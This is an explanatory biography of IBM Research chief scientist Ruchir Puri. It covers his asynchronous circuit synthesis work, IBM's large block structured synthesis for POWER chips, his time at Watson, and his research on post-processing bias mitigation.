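# Ruchir Puri: from chip design automation to chief scientist of IBM Research

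## Who is Ruchir Puri, and what did he study?

Ruchir Puri is an Indian-American electrical engineer who became known for his work on automatic computer chip design and later moved into artificial intelligence. He is chief scientist of IBM Research, vice president of IBM Technology and Technical Community, and an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank. His IBM Research staff page listed all three titles in August 2026. He has been chief scientist since at least 2019, when the technology publisher O'Reilly introduced him by that title as a conference speaker.

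Puri took a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering at Kurukshetra in northern India, a master's in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur, and a doctorate at the University of Calgary in Canada. AAEOY's *Ruchir Puri*, a biography published by the Asian American Engineer of the Year awards in 2014, gives the years of these degrees. IT History Society's *Ruchir Puri* has the same dates but credits the awards biography, so it is not an independent source. There is better evidence for the master's and the doctorate. IIT Kanpur Alumni Association's *Past Distinguished Alumnus Awardees (DAA)* lists the master's under 1990, and Calgary's library holds the doctoral thesis, *A new approach for asynchronous circuit design* (1994), supervised by Jun Gu.

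Neither biography gives the year he joined IBM. Gu and Puri's *Asynchronous circuit synthesis with Boolean satisfiability*, a journal paper from August 1995, still lists Calgary as their address. Journals often print the address an author had when submitting, though, so he may have left before then. The mid-1990s is only a reasonable guess.

| Year | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bachelor's degree, National Institute of Technology, Kurukshetra | AAEOY |
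| 1990 | Master's degree, IIT Kanpur | IIT Kanpur Alumni Association |
| 1994 | PhD in electrical and computer engineering, University of Calgary | Puri |
| Probably mid-1990s | Joins IBM | Exact year uncertain |
| 2000–2002 | Adjunct professor at Columbia University, New York | IT History Society |
| 2012 | IBM Fellow | IT History Society |
| 2016–2019 | Chief technology officer and chief architect of IBM Watson, IBM's line of AI products | IBM Research |
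| By 2019 | Chief scientist of IBM Research | O'Reilly |

### From a description to a chip

A modern processor has billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers start by describing what the chip should do, in code much like a computer program. For example, they might specify that when a certain signal arrives, the chip adds two numbers and stores the result.

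The next step is logic synthesis, the automatic translation of that description into a network of logic gates. A gate is a small group of transistors that computes one simple function. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Synthesis software works out the logical equations, simplifies them, and picks matching gates from a library of ready-made cells. In the following step, physical design, other programs place each gate on the chip and route the wires between them. The finished layout determines the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit onto silicon. Engineers call the software for all these steps electronic design automation, or EDA. It also includes programs that check along the way whether the gates still behave as the original description requires.

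Most EDA tools assume that the chip has a clock, a signal that ticks at a steady rate throughout the circuit. Storage elements take in new values only on a tick, so the gates can pass through wrong values between ticks as long as they settle before the next one. This makes design much easier, because only the settled values matter.

### Circuits without a clock

Puri's doctoral research was on asynchronous circuits, which have no global clock. Their parts coordinate by exchanging signals. One part raises a "request" wire when its data are ready, and its neighbour raises an "acknowledge" wire after taking them. Such circuits can use less energy, and they are well suited to connecting parts that run at different speeds. But every change on a wire matters, so a brief false pulse, called a hazard, that would be harmless in a clocked circuit can start the next step too early.

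His new approach can be seen in the work he and Gu published around the same time. They presented it at the 1994 Design Automation Conference, in *A Modular Partitioning Approach for Asynchronous Circuit Synthesis*, and then in the 1995 journal paper. The fullest account is their patent, *Methodology and apparatus for modular partitioning for the machine design of asynchronous circuits*. The US patent office granted it on 21 November 1995, and a company called University Technologies International owns it.

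Their starting point is the signal transition graph, a notation that Tam-Anh Chu set out in a 1987 MIT thesis. The graph is a diagram of events joined by arrows. Each event is a signal rising from 0 to 1 (x+) or falling from 1 to 0 (x−), and an arrow means one event must come before another. Events with no arrows between them, direct or indirect, can happen in either order.

Puri and Gu give a small example with three signals, x, y and z. After x rises, y and z can rise in either order. After z has risen, x falls. Once y has risen and x has fallen, z falls, then y falls, and the cycle begins again. To turn this diagram into gates, the software follows every possible order of events and records each state the circuit can be in. This example has eight states, and the values of x, y and z give each one its own three-digit code, from 000 to 111.

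Suppose y is the output that needs a circuit. For each state, the software computes the value y should have next, which is its present value unless y is about to change. In state 000, y is 0 and stays 0. In state 010, y is 1 but about to fall, so its next value is also 0. In the other six states, y either is 1 and stays there or is about to rise, so its next value is 1. Those six are exactly the states in which x or z is 1, so the circuit for y is a single OR gate, y = x or z.

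### Two states with one code

That example works out neatly because no two states share a code, which is seldom true of real specifications. Another example in the patent has one input, one output and five states, with the codes 00, 10, 01, 11 and 01. A cycle would produce these states if the input and output rose in either order, then the input fell, and then the output fell. The code 01 (input 0, output 1) therefore describes two different states. In the first, the output has risen before the input and must stay at 1 until the input rises. In the second, the input has already fallen and the output must fall too.

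Logic gates respond only to the present signals, which are identical in these two states, so no arrangement of gates can hold the output in one state and drop it in the other. The solution is to add an internal signal, one more bit of memory, that has a different value in each state.

Finding values for that bit is a problem of Boolean satisfiability, usually shortened to SAT. A SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of them a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause at once. Write x1 for the new bit in one of the clashing states and x2 for the same bit in the other. They have to differ, which takes two clauses:

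(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)

The first clause fails if both bits are 0, and the second fails if both are 1. So one bit must be 0 and the other 1, and either order works.

If the bit is 0 in one state and 1 in another, it has to rise somewhere between them and fall again before the cycle repeats. The full method therefore allows four values in each state (0, 1, rising and falling) and uses two true-or-false variables per state for each added bit. Further clauses keep the sequence of values consistent and prevent a change in the new bit from cancelling another change that was about to happen.

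The formulas get large very fast, partly because the number of states does. Ten signals that can change in any order already produce 1,024 combinations. Each extra variable in the SAT problem also doubles the number of possible assignments, and in the worst case a solver has to search through a large share of them. A small example in the patent, with four signals and 18 states, has eight clashes between states and needs two added bits, which leads to 72 variables and 1,012 clauses. A benchmark circuit called mmu0, with 174 states, leads to 1,044 variables and 35,386 clauses.

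### Splitting the graph

Gu and Puri avoided writing the big formula. Their program takes the circuit's outputs one at a time and builds a smaller graph for each. It keeps the signals whose changes directly trigger that output, then tries leaving out each of the others. Leaving out a signal merges the states on either side of its changes. If the merger creates no new clashes and no need for more added bits, the signal stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back.

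This leaves a smaller SAT problem about one output. The program solves it, adding another bit if the formula has no solution. It then copies the new values back into the full graph, giving each original state that was merged the value of its merged state. Then it moves on to the next output, with some of the clashes already gone.

In the 18-state example, one of the two outputs does not depend on the other. Leaving out that other output reduces the graph from 18 states to ten, the clashes from eight to three, and the added bits from two to one. By the same two-variables-per-state rule, the formula shrinks from 72 variables to 20. The effect was much larger for mmu0. The program had three formulas to solve, and the two biggest had 96 variables and 954 clauses each.

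Chu's thesis had already described how to split specifications into one piece per signal, and Peter Vanbekbergen and colleagues had turned the clash problem into SAT in 1992. Puri and Gu added a way to use the pieces to keep the SAT problems small, for a broader class of specifications than most earlier tools could accept.

In their 1995 paper, Gu and Puri reported improvements of "many orders of magnitude" in computing time, along with smaller circuits. The patent gives detailed figures from 23 benchmark specifications run on a Sun workstation. It compares the split method with Vanbekbergen's direct SAT method and with one by Luciano Lavagno and colleagues, which converts the graph into a state table. Circuit area is given as the number of literals, which are occurrences of signals in the final equations. The results for six of the larger circuits follow.

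| Circuit | States | Split method | Direct SAT | State table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mr0 | 302 | 2.80 s, 41 literals | No result after 3,600 s | 1,084.5 s, 86 literals |
| mr1 | 190 | 1.73 s, 55 literals | No result after 872.9 s | 237.5 s, 53 literals |
| mmu0 | 174 | 0.87 s, 49 literals | No result after 406.3 s | Program error |
| mmu1 | 82 | 0.37 s, 50 literals | No result after 101.3 s | 47.8 s, 37 literals |
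| sbuf-ram-write | 58 | 0.36 s, 59 literals | 5.21 s, 74 literals | 54.6 s, 35 literals |
| nak-pa | 56 | 0.20 s, 25 literals | 0.08 s, 32 literals | 20.8 s, 41 literals |

The speed result is convincing for the four biggest circuits, where speed matters most: direct SAT gave no answer, while the split method took under three seconds. "Many orders of magnitude" overstates the gain, which on these figures is mostly a factor of a hundred to a few hundred, and a little over a thousand in the one case where the rival program ran for an hour without success. Direct SAT was as fast or faster on every circuit with 56 states or fewer, but that hardly counts against the split method, since both took only a fraction of a second.

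The evidence that the method produces smaller circuits is weaker. Puri and Gu report an average saving of 12 percent over direct SAT and 9 percent over the state-table method. But of the 20 circuits on which the state-table method also produced an answer, theirs was smaller on ten, larger on eight and equal on two. Most of the advantage comes from one circuit, mr0. Without it, the totals are almost the same, at 505 literals for the split method and 501 for the state-table method.

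Any set of values that satisfies the clauses gives a working circuit, but some give smaller circuits than others. In the patent, Puri and Gu therefore described a second, slower solver that can find smaller circuits. It uses a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of all the solutions to a formula. The shortest route through the chart fixes the fewest variables, which leaves the most freedom to simplify the gates afterwards. Puri and Gu reported an average area saving of 20 percent over the state-table method. On mmu1, this solver cut the circuit from 50 literals to 38, but the running time rose from 0.37 seconds to 28. On mr0, it took 58 seconds and did not make the circuit smaller.

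Other researchers kept working on the same clash problem. Cortadella, Kishinevsky and colleagues (1996), in *Methodology and tools for state encoding in asynchronous circuit synthesis*, proposed a different approach that groups states that behave alike with respect to a given signal change. Asynchronous design never replaced clocked design. Thirty years after Puri's thesis, Esimai (2024) found that the mainstream chip industry still made little use of it, and gave the shortage of design tools as one reason.

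## What did he change in IBM's chip design, and what was he honoured for?

In the early 2000s, IBM's engineers still drew much of a fast processor by hand. Northrop and Lu (2001), in *A Semi-custom Design Flow in High-performance Microprocessor Design*, described how the company built its mainframe processors. Engineers divided the chip into about six units, and each unit into macros, blocks designed as one piece. A chip had about 200 different macros, each with 1,000 to 100,000 or more transistors. Memory arrays took up about a third of the area. Synthesis software already produced another third, the control logic. The rest was dataflow, the circuits that move numbers around and calculate with them. Engineers drew and tuned these circuits transistor by transistor, which is called custom design.

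Custom design worked well where a circuit repeats, because an engineer could draw the part that handles one bit, copy it for the other bits and pack the copies tightly. But it was slow, and it forced the team to fix the chip's plan early. *Converged large block and structured synthesis for high performance microprocessor designs* (Cho, Kravets and colleagues, 2012), a patent that lists Puri among its inventors, explains that macros had to be small enough for one person to design, and that finishing and checking each one took so much labour that teams could not try many alternatives. So they usually waited until they had the logic and a floorplan, the map that sets the size and position of every macro, before starting on the macros. When the logic changed later, as it always did, they had to fit the changes into the same floorplan.

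Northrop and Lu report that the designers of an adder in IBM's POWER4 processor had to guess when certain control signals would arrive, and arranged the circuit on the assumption that they would come early. The designers discovered that this was wrong only after the first version of the chip had gone to the factory. Northrop and Lu's remedy was a partly automated method that could redo the adder's layout in less than a day, though an engineer still had to draw the circuit diagram.

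### Lower voltage where there is time to spare

Puri worked on automated chip design, and much of his earlier research at IBM was about doing more with synthesized circuits. In *Pushing ASIC Performance in a Power Envelope*, a 2003 Design Automation Conference paper, Puri, Stok and six colleagues from IBM and the University of Michigan looked for ways to save power in application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). These are chips for a particular job that engineers assemble largely from ready-made cells.

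A chip's clock can tick only as fast as its slowest chain of gates allows. That chain is the critical path. Gates on other chains finish early and then wait for the next tick, so they could run more slowly without slowing the chip. Lowering their supply voltage does this and saves energy. The power a gate uses for switching is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where a is how often the gate switches, C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Because the voltage counts twice, going from 1.5 volts to 1.2 cuts switching power by 36 percent.

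When a low-voltage gate feeds a high-voltage one, a "1" at 1.2 volts is too weak to turn the receiving transistor fully off, so current keeps leaking through it. A small circuit called a level converter has to raise the signal's voltage first. The usual converter needed both supplies, so it could sit only on the border between the two voltage regions. Puri and his co-authors used a new one that needs only the higher supply and can go anywhere in the high-voltage region. In IBM's 130-nanometre technology, it was up to 5 percent faster than the usual converter and used about half the power.

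Their software first designs the whole circuit at the higher voltage. It also places the gates roughly, because wire delays help determine which paths are critical. It then gives the lower voltage to cells with time to spare. It prioritises cells that feed one another, which reduces the number of converters needed, and cells that are already close together. Finally, it shifts cells slightly to form "voltage islands", patches that share a supply. Several islands can fit in one row of cells.

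The team tried this on an IBM processor core with about 50,000 cells, using supplies of 1.5 and 1.2 volts. It cut total power by 8 percent without increasing delay or area, which is about what one would expect if a quarter of the core's power went to gates that could run at the lower voltage. The same paper gives 60 to 65 percent as achievable in theory, but that figure assumes two kinds of transistor as well as two supplies, with the lower supply at about half the higher one. The paper describes such estimates as a best case because they leave out the overhead of converters.

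The paper also reports a way to make chips faster with almost no increase in power. Designers normally try to make the clock tick reach every latch, or storage element, at the same moment. If the tick reaches one latch slightly late, the signals coming into it have more time and the signals leaving it have less. Software can use this to give slow paths time that fast paths don't need. On three chip designs, this shortened the clock cycle by 2.3, 6.7 and 32 percent. The results vary widely because the method only helps where a slow path is next to a fast one.

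### Large blocks that keep their structure

Puri's best-known engineering work is large block structured synthesis, or LBSS. He and eleven IBM colleagues applied for the patent in August 2010, and the US patent office granted it in September 2012. LBSS was meant to let software design much larger blocks than one person could, including dataflow that engineers used to draw by hand.

Ordinary synthesis handles dataflow badly because it does not detect the repeated structure. A datapath, the circuit that carries out an operation on a whole number, consists of nearly identical slices, one for each bit. Xiang, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Network Flow Based Datapath Bit Slicing*, point out that the slices of a real circuit seldom match exactly. One may use a NAND gate where its neighbour uses an AND gate followed by an inverter, and in an adder each slice passes a carry to the next. A human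 designer can still recognise the repetition and line the slices up, which keeps the wires short, but a placement program processes the circuit as a mass of gates and wires and may scatter them.

With LBSS, engineers first decide what goes into a block. They can merge several existing macros, which lets the software improve the circuit across the old boundaries, or divide a complete unit. If they do neither, the placement program may put a gate anywhere in a very large area, and gates on a critical path can be so far apart that the wires between them cause most of the delay. So LBSS uses "movebounds", fences that keep a group of gates within one region. Engineers can draw the fences themselves or let the software reconstruct them from the old macros. Moving a fence is much less work than redrawing a macro.

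Engineers then add whatever structure they want to keep. They can mark the signals that form a datapath, fix the position of particular gates or latches, and give some wires priority. They can also embed finished hand-drawn circuits, and the software can find places for these circuits by itself. To use a hand-drawn adder, for example, it looks for clusters of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ and are common in arithmetic. It then checks whether any nearby group of gates computes the same function as the adder.

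After logic synthesis turns the description into gates, the software picks out the datapaths and places them. The patent illustrates this with nine gates that belong in three rows of three. An ordinary placement program, designed to keep the wires short, puts two of the gates in each other's rows. LBSS moves them to the correct rows and ties every gate to its assigned position with an imaginary wire. The placement program then runs again and treats the imaginary wires like real ones, so it pulls the gates towards their rows while still shortening the connections between them. A last pass ignores the imaginary wires and makes small improvements.

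Next the software places the buffers that distribute the clock. Most design flows do this later, but a fast processor needs large clock buffers, and inserting them late would disrupt an already tuned layout. The software then resizes gates and adds more buffers until signals arrive on time, which makes gates overlap. Gates can fill more than 90 percent of the space in a datapath, so an ordinary program that clears overlaps may move some gates far and break up the rows. The LBSS version keeps the rows aligned. After another program has drawn the wires, the software corrects the timing again, using the electrical properties of the actual wires instead of estimates.

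If the block misses its targets for timing, area, power or wiring, the engineers change the original description, the embedded circuits or the settings, and run the process again. Most of the process is automatic, so they can start while the logic is still changing and use the results to choose between designs. They no longer have to freeze the floorplan first.

A large block needs more late corrections than a small macro and is harder to correct by hand. Sometimes the factory has already made the masks for the transistors, and only the wires can still change. LBSS therefore includes software that finds the smallest piece of logic a correction affects and leaves the rest alone.

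### Results in POWER and System z

Most of the figures come from a 2014 talk about POWER8, a server processor with 12 cores and 4.2 billion transistors. The talk, *Bridging High Performance and Low Power in the era of Big Data* by Puri, Acar and colleagues, reports that POWER8 had 30 percent fewer unique blocks than POWER7. It also reports a 15 percent reduction in area and a three- to tenfold speedup in gate-level sign-off, the final checks on a block. The slides name POWER7 as the comparison only for the number of blocks, so the baseline for the other two gains is unclear.

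The team synthesized larger blocks than before, including the instruction fetch unit as one block of 580,000 gates and an arithmetic unit as one block of 697,000. But they also embedded ready-made memory arrays and register files (small, fast memories), 37 in the fetch unit and 20 in the arithmetic unit. The IT History Society describes Puri's work as "virtually eliminating custom hand designs", which overstates the change if the claim includes these memories.

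The slides include a direct test of how close the software came to a human designer in placing the latches in a datapath. Once these are well placed, the placement program tends to put the other gates in sensible places too. The team compared latches placed by a designer with latches placed by software, and measured both against conventional synthesis.

| Improvement over conventional synthesis | Designer places latches | Software places latches |
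|---|---|---|
| Timing | 28% | 16% |
| Wire length | 30% | 27% |
| Area | 5% | 2% |

Automation achieved nine tenths of the designer's reduction in wire length but less than three fifths of the timing gain, so a good designer could still improve the fastest circuits in ways the software could not. The slides do not give the number of circuits compared. *LatchPlanner* (Cho, Xiang and colleagues, 2013), which Puri co-wrote, reports a broader test. Its program groups the latches, positions each group and then arranges the latches inside it. On 18 industrial designs, it shortened the wires by 32 percent compared with a commercial placement program and reduced area by 3 percent. It also cut total negative slack, the sum of the delays by which signals miss their deadlines, by 25 percent.

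*POWER8 design methodology innovations for improving productivity and reducing power* (Ziegler, Puri and colleagues, 2014) reports that each POWER8 chip socket delivered 2.5 times the performance of POWER7+ at the same power. The design method can account for only part of that gain, since POWER8 also had 12 cores instead of eight and used a newer manufacturing process. According to Puri's slides, design effort saved 17 percent of the chip's total power. Some of this saving came from trying many synthesis settings on the macros with the most to gain, then wiring and tuning only the best versions, but the slides don't give a separate figure for it.

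James Warnock, an IBM distinguished engineer who presented the company's 5.5-gigahertz System z processor at a conference in February 2013, described a similar change in its mainframes. Dempsey (2013), in *ISSCC 2013*, quotes him as saying that LBSS had led to "a fundamental shift" from custom transistor-level design to automated design with gates. This supports Puri's account but is not independent of it, because Puri and 22 others wrote the paper behind the talk, *5.5GHz system z microprocessor and multi-chip module* (Warnock, Chan and colleagues, 2013).

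The method also needed further work. WikiChip Fuse's *ISSCC 2018*, a report on a later IBM talk, shows that the large blocks in the z13 mainframe processor contained a lot of empty space. In the next model, z14, IBM shrank one arithmetic unit from 3.9 square millimetres to 1.3 while adding circuits to it. A finer manufacturing process explains some of the reduction, but the unit also used its area 31 percent more efficiently. Warnock had already described large-block synthesis for the earlier System z chip, so WikiChip Fuse cannot be right that z13 was IBM's first design to use it.

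Other chipmakers were also moving away from hand design. Chinnery (2013), in *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, estimates that a highly automated design process is about 16 times as productive as full custom design. He cites System z and AMD's Bobcat and Jaguar cores as examples of the trend. Toshiba had gone further in 2007, when it synthesized a core of the Cell processor that had originally been mostly custom. Its version was 12.5 percent faster than a custom one in the same generation of technology and took up 30 percent less area. But in 2013 Chinnery still described automated datapath placement as "on the horizon". Puri's group had concentrated on this part of the problem, which is the best reason to see LBSS as more than IBM catching up with the industry.

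### Honours, academic posts and publications

The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made Puri a Fellow in its 2007 class, a grade it gives for an extraordinary record of accomplishment. The notice from IEEE CEDA (2007), its council on design automation, cites his work on "automated logical and physical design of electronic circuits". He was elected in 2006, well before LBSS, so the fellowship recognized his earlier research. AAEOY adds the word "pioneering", which is not in the IEEE notice.

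LBSS is closer to the reason for his other major title, IBM Fellow, which he and six other employees received in April 2012. CIO Insight's *IBM Announces 2012 IBM Fellows* (2012) reports that he had "led the fundamental transformation of microprocessor design" in the company's high-performance systems and directed teams from its research and hardware divisions. The patents and papers confirm that he took part, but they list many names and do not show who led the work, so the evidence for his leadership comes mainly from IBM. The company had named only 238 Fellows by April 2012, and IBM (2026) puts the total at 341 as of March 2026.

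His other honours include lecture programmes, a visiting chair and awards.

| Year | Honour | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2006 | ACM Distinguished Speaker | A place in the lecture programme of the Association for Computing Machinery | IT History Society |
| 2010–2011 | IEEE Circuits and Systems Distinguished Lecturer | A similar programme, run by an IEEE society | IT History Society |
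| 2011 | John von Neumann chair, University of Bonn | A visiting post at its institute for discrete mathematics | AAEOY |
| By 2014 | Mehboob Khan outstanding mentor award | An award from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium that funds university research | AAEOY |
| 2014 | Asian American Engineer of the Year | A US award for engineers of Asian descent | IBM Research |
| 2022 | Distinguished Alumnus Award, IIT Kanpur | The institute's highest award for its former students | IIT Kanpur Alumni Association |

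ACM Distinguished Speaker is easy to confuse with ACM Fellow, a rank that the association gave to 52 members in 2012 (ACM, 2012), but none of Puri's biographies lists him as a Fellow. Education21's *IIT Kanpur honours Neha Verma and another 17 alumni* reports that he was one of 11 people to receive the Distinguished Alumnus Award at the institute's Foundation Day. IBM also gave him several internal awards, including the rank of Master Inventor in 2009 and a "Best of IBM" award in 2011 and 2012.

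Besides the chair in Bonn and the adjunct post at Columbia, Puri was a visiting scientist at Stanford University, according to IBM Research, which gives no date. He was an editor of *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems* from 2005 to 2007.

In 2014 AAEOY credited him with more than 50 US patents, including pending applications, and more than 120 publications. By August 2026 IBM Research listed more than 70 patents but still "over 120" papers, a count it may not have updated.

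## What did he do at IBM Watson from 2016 to 2019?

Puri moved into AI through the hardware it runs on. In the 2014 talk on POWER8, he and his colleagues argued that hardware built for one kind of work could improve performance and power efficiency tenfold or more. They wanted engineers to design new algorithms for that hardware, and concluded that specialization would be "indispensable" where both power and speed mattered.

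In their book *Analyzing Analytics*, Bordawekar, Blainey and Puri applied the same idea to data analysis. They describe 14 common methods from data mining, machine learning and data management, examine what kind of computation each needs, and look for ways to speed it up. UC Davis' *Synthesis Digital Library Update October, 2015* (2015) dates the book to October 2015 and places Puri at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center, a laboratory that shares its name with the AI business. Puri also worked on hardware for AI with Bordawekar and two co-authors of the 2014 talk. Patent Leaderboard, a website of US patent data, lists all four among the inventors of a 2021 patent on using accelerators for "concept analysis".

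An author's note in *IBM Deep Learning Service* (Bhattacharjee, Boag and colleagues, 2017) gives the best account of the change. According to the note, Puri led IBM Research's deep learning and machine learning platform initiative and was chief architect of Watson, responsible for architecture "across the range of Watson offerings". Authors or their employers usually write such notes, but this one is consistent with the talk and the book.

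By then, Watson had grown well beyond the system that won *Jeopardy!*. Research Live's *IBM Watson appoints CMO* describes it as IBM's AI and cloud platform division, with David Kenny as senior vice-president. Developers could use some of its services over the internet without building their own AI models. *Deep Learning in the Automotive Industry* (2017) lists Watson's image recognition service alongside similar services from Google and Microsoft. IBM also sold Watson products for particular industries, including medicine. An architect of such a range normally decides which components the products share, how they exchange data and what machines they run on. The author's note gives no examples of Puri's decisions.

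IBM Research dates his time as Watson's chief technology officer (CTO) and chief architect to 2016–2019. There is independent evidence for the middle of that period. TWIML AI's *Engineering the Future of AI with Ruchir Puri* (2017), an April podcast interview, introduces him as chief architect. Vanian (2018), in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*, gives him both titles on 19 September. The 2017 sources mention only chief architect, so he may have become CTO later.

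O'Reilly's page for a 2018 conference already calls him chief scientist and describes the Watson post as a previous job. But the biography is undated, and the year 2018 comes only from the page's copyright line. He most likely changed jobs between late September 2018 and sometime in 2019.

### A service for training neural networks

The Deep Learning Service is the platform from this period most clearly linked to Puri. A neural network learns from a very large set of examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training usually requires graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that training even a simple model on 2.5 million images could take six days on one GPU. Using several GPUs was faster, but researchers had to set up the machines and deal with breakdowns themselves.

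Users of IBM's service uploaded a model, said where the training data were and chose how much computing power they wanted. The service found machines, ran the training and returned the trained model. It accepted models written with Caffe, Torch or TensorFlow, three popular software packages for deep learning.

When a job used several machines, each one had a complete copy of the model and trained it on a different part of the data, with a shared counter recording which parts were already taken. From time to time, each machine sent its weights to a central "parameter server", which combined them and sent back the result. With ten machines, this takes 20 messages per round, compared with 90 if every machine sent its weights to every other.

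IBM tried the service on 18 September 2016 with about 85 people from universities, three quarters of whom had never used a deep learning package. They ran more than 200 jobs in three hours. IBM gave them an image recognition model whose settings made it about 71 percent accurate and challenged them to improve it within an hour. They reached 72.3 percent on average, and some passed 77 percent. The trial also exposed a fault in the service, which kept sending jobs to a machine whose GPUs had stopped responding.

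This is good evidence that beginners could use the service, but it doesn't show how much time they saved, because nobody did the same work without the service. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that IBM's offering was more complete than Amazon's, which left much of the setup to the customer, and more flexible than Google's, which supported only TensorFlow. By 2018 the service was open to the public and IBM had released major parts of its code, according to *Dependability in a Multi-tenant Multi-framework Deep Learning as-a-Service Platform* (2018). Puri was one of the 2017 paper's 18 authors, so it is hard to tell how much of the design was his.

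### Criticism of Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, came under heavy criticism in July 2018 after the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* reports that company medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, the fault lay with IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who had trained the software on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients, and on the advice of a few specialists. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) adds that IBM executives knew about the problems.

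According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said that the software was trained to cover 13 cancers and that its recommendations were based on data from real patients. The documents contradict IBM on how the software learned, and they deserve more weight on that point because people inside IBM had little reason to make their own product look worse than it was. The documents are not evidence of injuries, and Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed.

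There is no evidence that Puri chose the training cases or worked on the product. He was responsible for architecture across Watson, which may have included the systems the product ran on, but the reported fault was in the product's medical training.

In public, Puri was more cautious about AI than much of the publicity around Watson. *Watson Chief Architect* (Linke, 2017) reports that he told an MIT panel in July 2017 that there was "a lot of hype around AI" and that it could still do very little. The same article praises Watson for diagnosing a rare leukaemia in ten minutes, but does not attribute that claim to Puri.

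### Correcting a model from outside

In September 2018 IBM launched a cloud service to detect bias in AI models. Puri told Vanian it could inspect a model's decisions as it made them, such as refusing a loan. VentureBeat reported in *IBM announces cloud service to help businesses detect and mitigate AI bias* (2018) that a month earlier, IBM researchers had proposed "factsheets" to show customers how a company had built and tested an AI service.

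Puri also did technical research on bias. He co-wrote *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2018), which lists him last of six authors and gives his affiliation as the IBM Watson AI Platform. The method changes some of a model's decisions after the model makes them. It needs no access to the training process or the model's inner workings, so a company can use it on a model it bought.

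The method combines two ideas of fairness. Group fairness means that some statistic should be about equal across groups, such as men and women. The statistic here is disparate impact:

disparate impact = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the advantaged group

A common rule accepts values from 0.8 to 1.25. Individual fairness means that similar people should be treated similarly. The paper tests this by changing only a person's protected attribute, such as sex or race, and running the model again. If the decision changes, the model is biased in that person's case.

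Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The disparate impact is 40/60, or 0.67, which is too low. Approving eight more women would raise it to 0.8, but the bank has to decide which eight. The model gives each applicant a score and approves those above 0.5. Here are three of the women:

| Applicant | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Difference | Decision after correction |
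|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Changes to approval |
| B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 | Still a refusal |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Still an approval |

An older method, reject option classification, changes decisions for the people whose scores are closest to 0.5. It would approve B before A, even though the model would also have refused B if she were a man. It would also refuse some men who scored just above 0.5. Another method, equalized odds post-processing, changes decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on each person's group and the model's original decision. Lohia and colleagues instead change decisions for the women whose scores rise most when the software changes their sex to male, and leave decisions about men alone.

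First, the software calculates these differences for a set of past applicants from the disadvantaged group. It sets a cutoff that brings disparate impact into the accepted range, and labels everyone above the cutoff as likely to have suffered bias. It then trains a second, simpler model to predict that label from a person's other details. If the second model predicts bias for a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, she gets the decision the original model would give a man with the same details.

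With the second model, the software doesn't have to test every new applicant directly. When there are several protected attributes, each with many possible values, direct testing could mean running the original model many times per person, and some companies pay for each run. The cutoff also keeps the software from changing more decisions than group fairness requires. Unlike the two rival methods, this one doesn't need the correct answers for past cases, such as who repaid a loan.

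### How well the correction worked

The team tested the method on three public datasets, each with two protected attributes, which made six tests.

| Dataset | People | Favourable outcome | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, from the 1994 US census | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Low credit risk | Sex, age |
| COMPAS, on reoffending | 6,167 | Does not reoffend | Sex, race |

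They randomly divided each dataset 25 times, using 60 percent to train the original model, 20 percent to set up the correction and 20 percent to test it. The model that predicts bias had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on biased and unbiased cases) above 85 percent in all six tests when the original model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the lowest figure was about 80 percent.

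The new method was the only one of the three that consistently improved both kinds of fairness while keeping accuracy close to the original model's. It reduced individual bias more than the other two methods on German Credit and COMPAS. Reject option classification reduced it more on Adult, but lost accuracy there. It also beat the new method on disparate impact in five of the six tests, so a company that cares only about group fairness might prefer it. But the other two methods sometimes made individual bias worse, which the new method never did. Equalized odds post-processing did poorly on disparate impact, though the test was not entirely fair, since its inventors designed it to equalize error rates between groups.

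*Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) describes a later method that prioritizes the people facing the greatest unfairness. It reports that the method corrects bias faster and changes fewer decisions than previous work.

### Bias the data do not show

The paper's test works only if the model uses the protected attribute. If a bank leaves sex out of the data, the software has nothing to change, but the model may still treat women worse because of other details that differ between men and women. Puri and two colleagues addressed this problem in a patent, *Automatic correction of indirect bias in machine learning models* (Bhide, Chamarthy and Puri, 2021), which describes two versions of it. IBM applied for the patent on 31 October 2018, and the US patent office granted it on 20 July 2021.

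In "transitive bias", the model's data lacks an attribute that the company holds elsewhere. A bank's loan model might use only name, address and income, while the bank's customer records also include gender, height and hair colour. The software measures how strongly each extra attribute correlates with the model's decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives the bank a ranked list of the attributes.

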